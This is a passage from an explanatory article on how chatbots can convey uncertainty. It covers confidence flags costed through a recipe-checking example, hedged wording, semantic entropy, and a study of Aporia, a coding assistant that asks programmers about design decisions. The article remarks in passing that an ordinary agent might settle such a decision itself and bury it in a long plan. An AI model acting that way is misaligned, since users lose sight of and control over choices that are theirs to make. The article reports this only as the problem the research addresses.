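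Flags can still save time when each error wastes little of it. Suppose a failed cake wastes 60 minutes of the cook's time and a check takes 6. Checking all 100 recipes takes 600 minutes. If she checks only the 62 flagged at an AUROC of 0.71, she spends about 370 minutes on checks and loses about 115 to the remaining errors. But if a failed cake wastes 200 minutes, even the unflagged recipes are worth checking, because 5% of them are wrong and checking saves time whenever the error rate is above 3%.

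Yona and colleagues propose a more modest purpose for expressions of confidence. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. Developers could test this by rerunning the request. Users would learn whether answers are likely to vary, but they would get no warning of errors the model makes consistently. The users Warren and colleagues interviewed gave "confidence" other meanings, so a chatbot would have to explain the new one.

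### Bringing an agent's decisions to the user

Sometimes answers vary because the request left a choice open. The agent can then find out which option the user wants by asking, but not from a confidence score. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues tested this approach in April 2026 with a coding assistant that asks the programmer about design decisions.

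In one example, a programmer wants to control who can see papers submitted to a conference. Aporia prompts the programmer to decide whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, showing arguments for "yes" and "no" and a link to the relevant code. The programmer's answer goes into an editable list, and Aporia writes tests for it. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, Aporia writes the feature and runs the tests. An ordinary agent might make this decision itself and mention it somewhere in a long plan.

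Fourteen people who programmed with AI every week each added one feature with Aporia and another with Claude Code, a standard coding agent. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each task took up to 25 minutes. Afterwards, participants described the rules in their program without looking at it, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code.

| | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
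| Rules described per person | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Descriptions that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that people left out, per person | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Participants averaged about 0.5 contradictions (wrong statements) each with Aporia and 1.3 with Claude Code, a statistically significant difference. The difference in omitted rules could be due to chance. A wrong description can have serious consequences. One participant wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", although the program let them open the papers.

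Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, yet reported no significant difference in workload. Some found its questions irrelevant or too obvious, and opinions of the tests were mixed.

The study measured how well people knew their own programs, not how many of the agent's errors they caught, and a programmer can describe a rule accurately without noticing that it is bad. Because Aporia combines questions, a list and tests, the results also don't show which of these helped.

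### Comparison with showing whole answers

None of these experiments compared its display with a set of whole answers, such as Lee and colleagues used in their work on multiple passages. The comparison below is therefore based on how the displays work and on the separate results for each.

| Display | What the user reads | What she must understand | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten whole answers | About 3,000 words for ten recipes | That wording varies normally and agreement isn't proof | Errors in every answer, and conflicts that she overlooks |
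| Semantic entropy | One number | That zero means agreement, which can be wrong | Consistent errors, and the location of any other error |
| Hedged wording | A few extra words | How strong a warning the phrase is | Errors in confident answers |
| Marked passages | One answer, with attention to the marks | Whether a mark means a likely mistake or several good options | Errors outside the marks |
| Aporia's questions | A series of short questions and arguments | What each choice would do | Choices it never raises, and faults its tests miss |

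Whole answers take longest to read, but they show exactly what is in dispute. The cook can't tell from a score of 0.88 bits whether to look up the flour or the icing. The programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly objected that a single score for a whole program would not help them find errors.

A score could determine when a chatbot shows a user more information, but extra answers are not always the best thing to show. Reading ten versions of each of the 62 flagged recipes would take the cook about 744 minutes, while checking all 100 recipes against the cookbook would take her 600.
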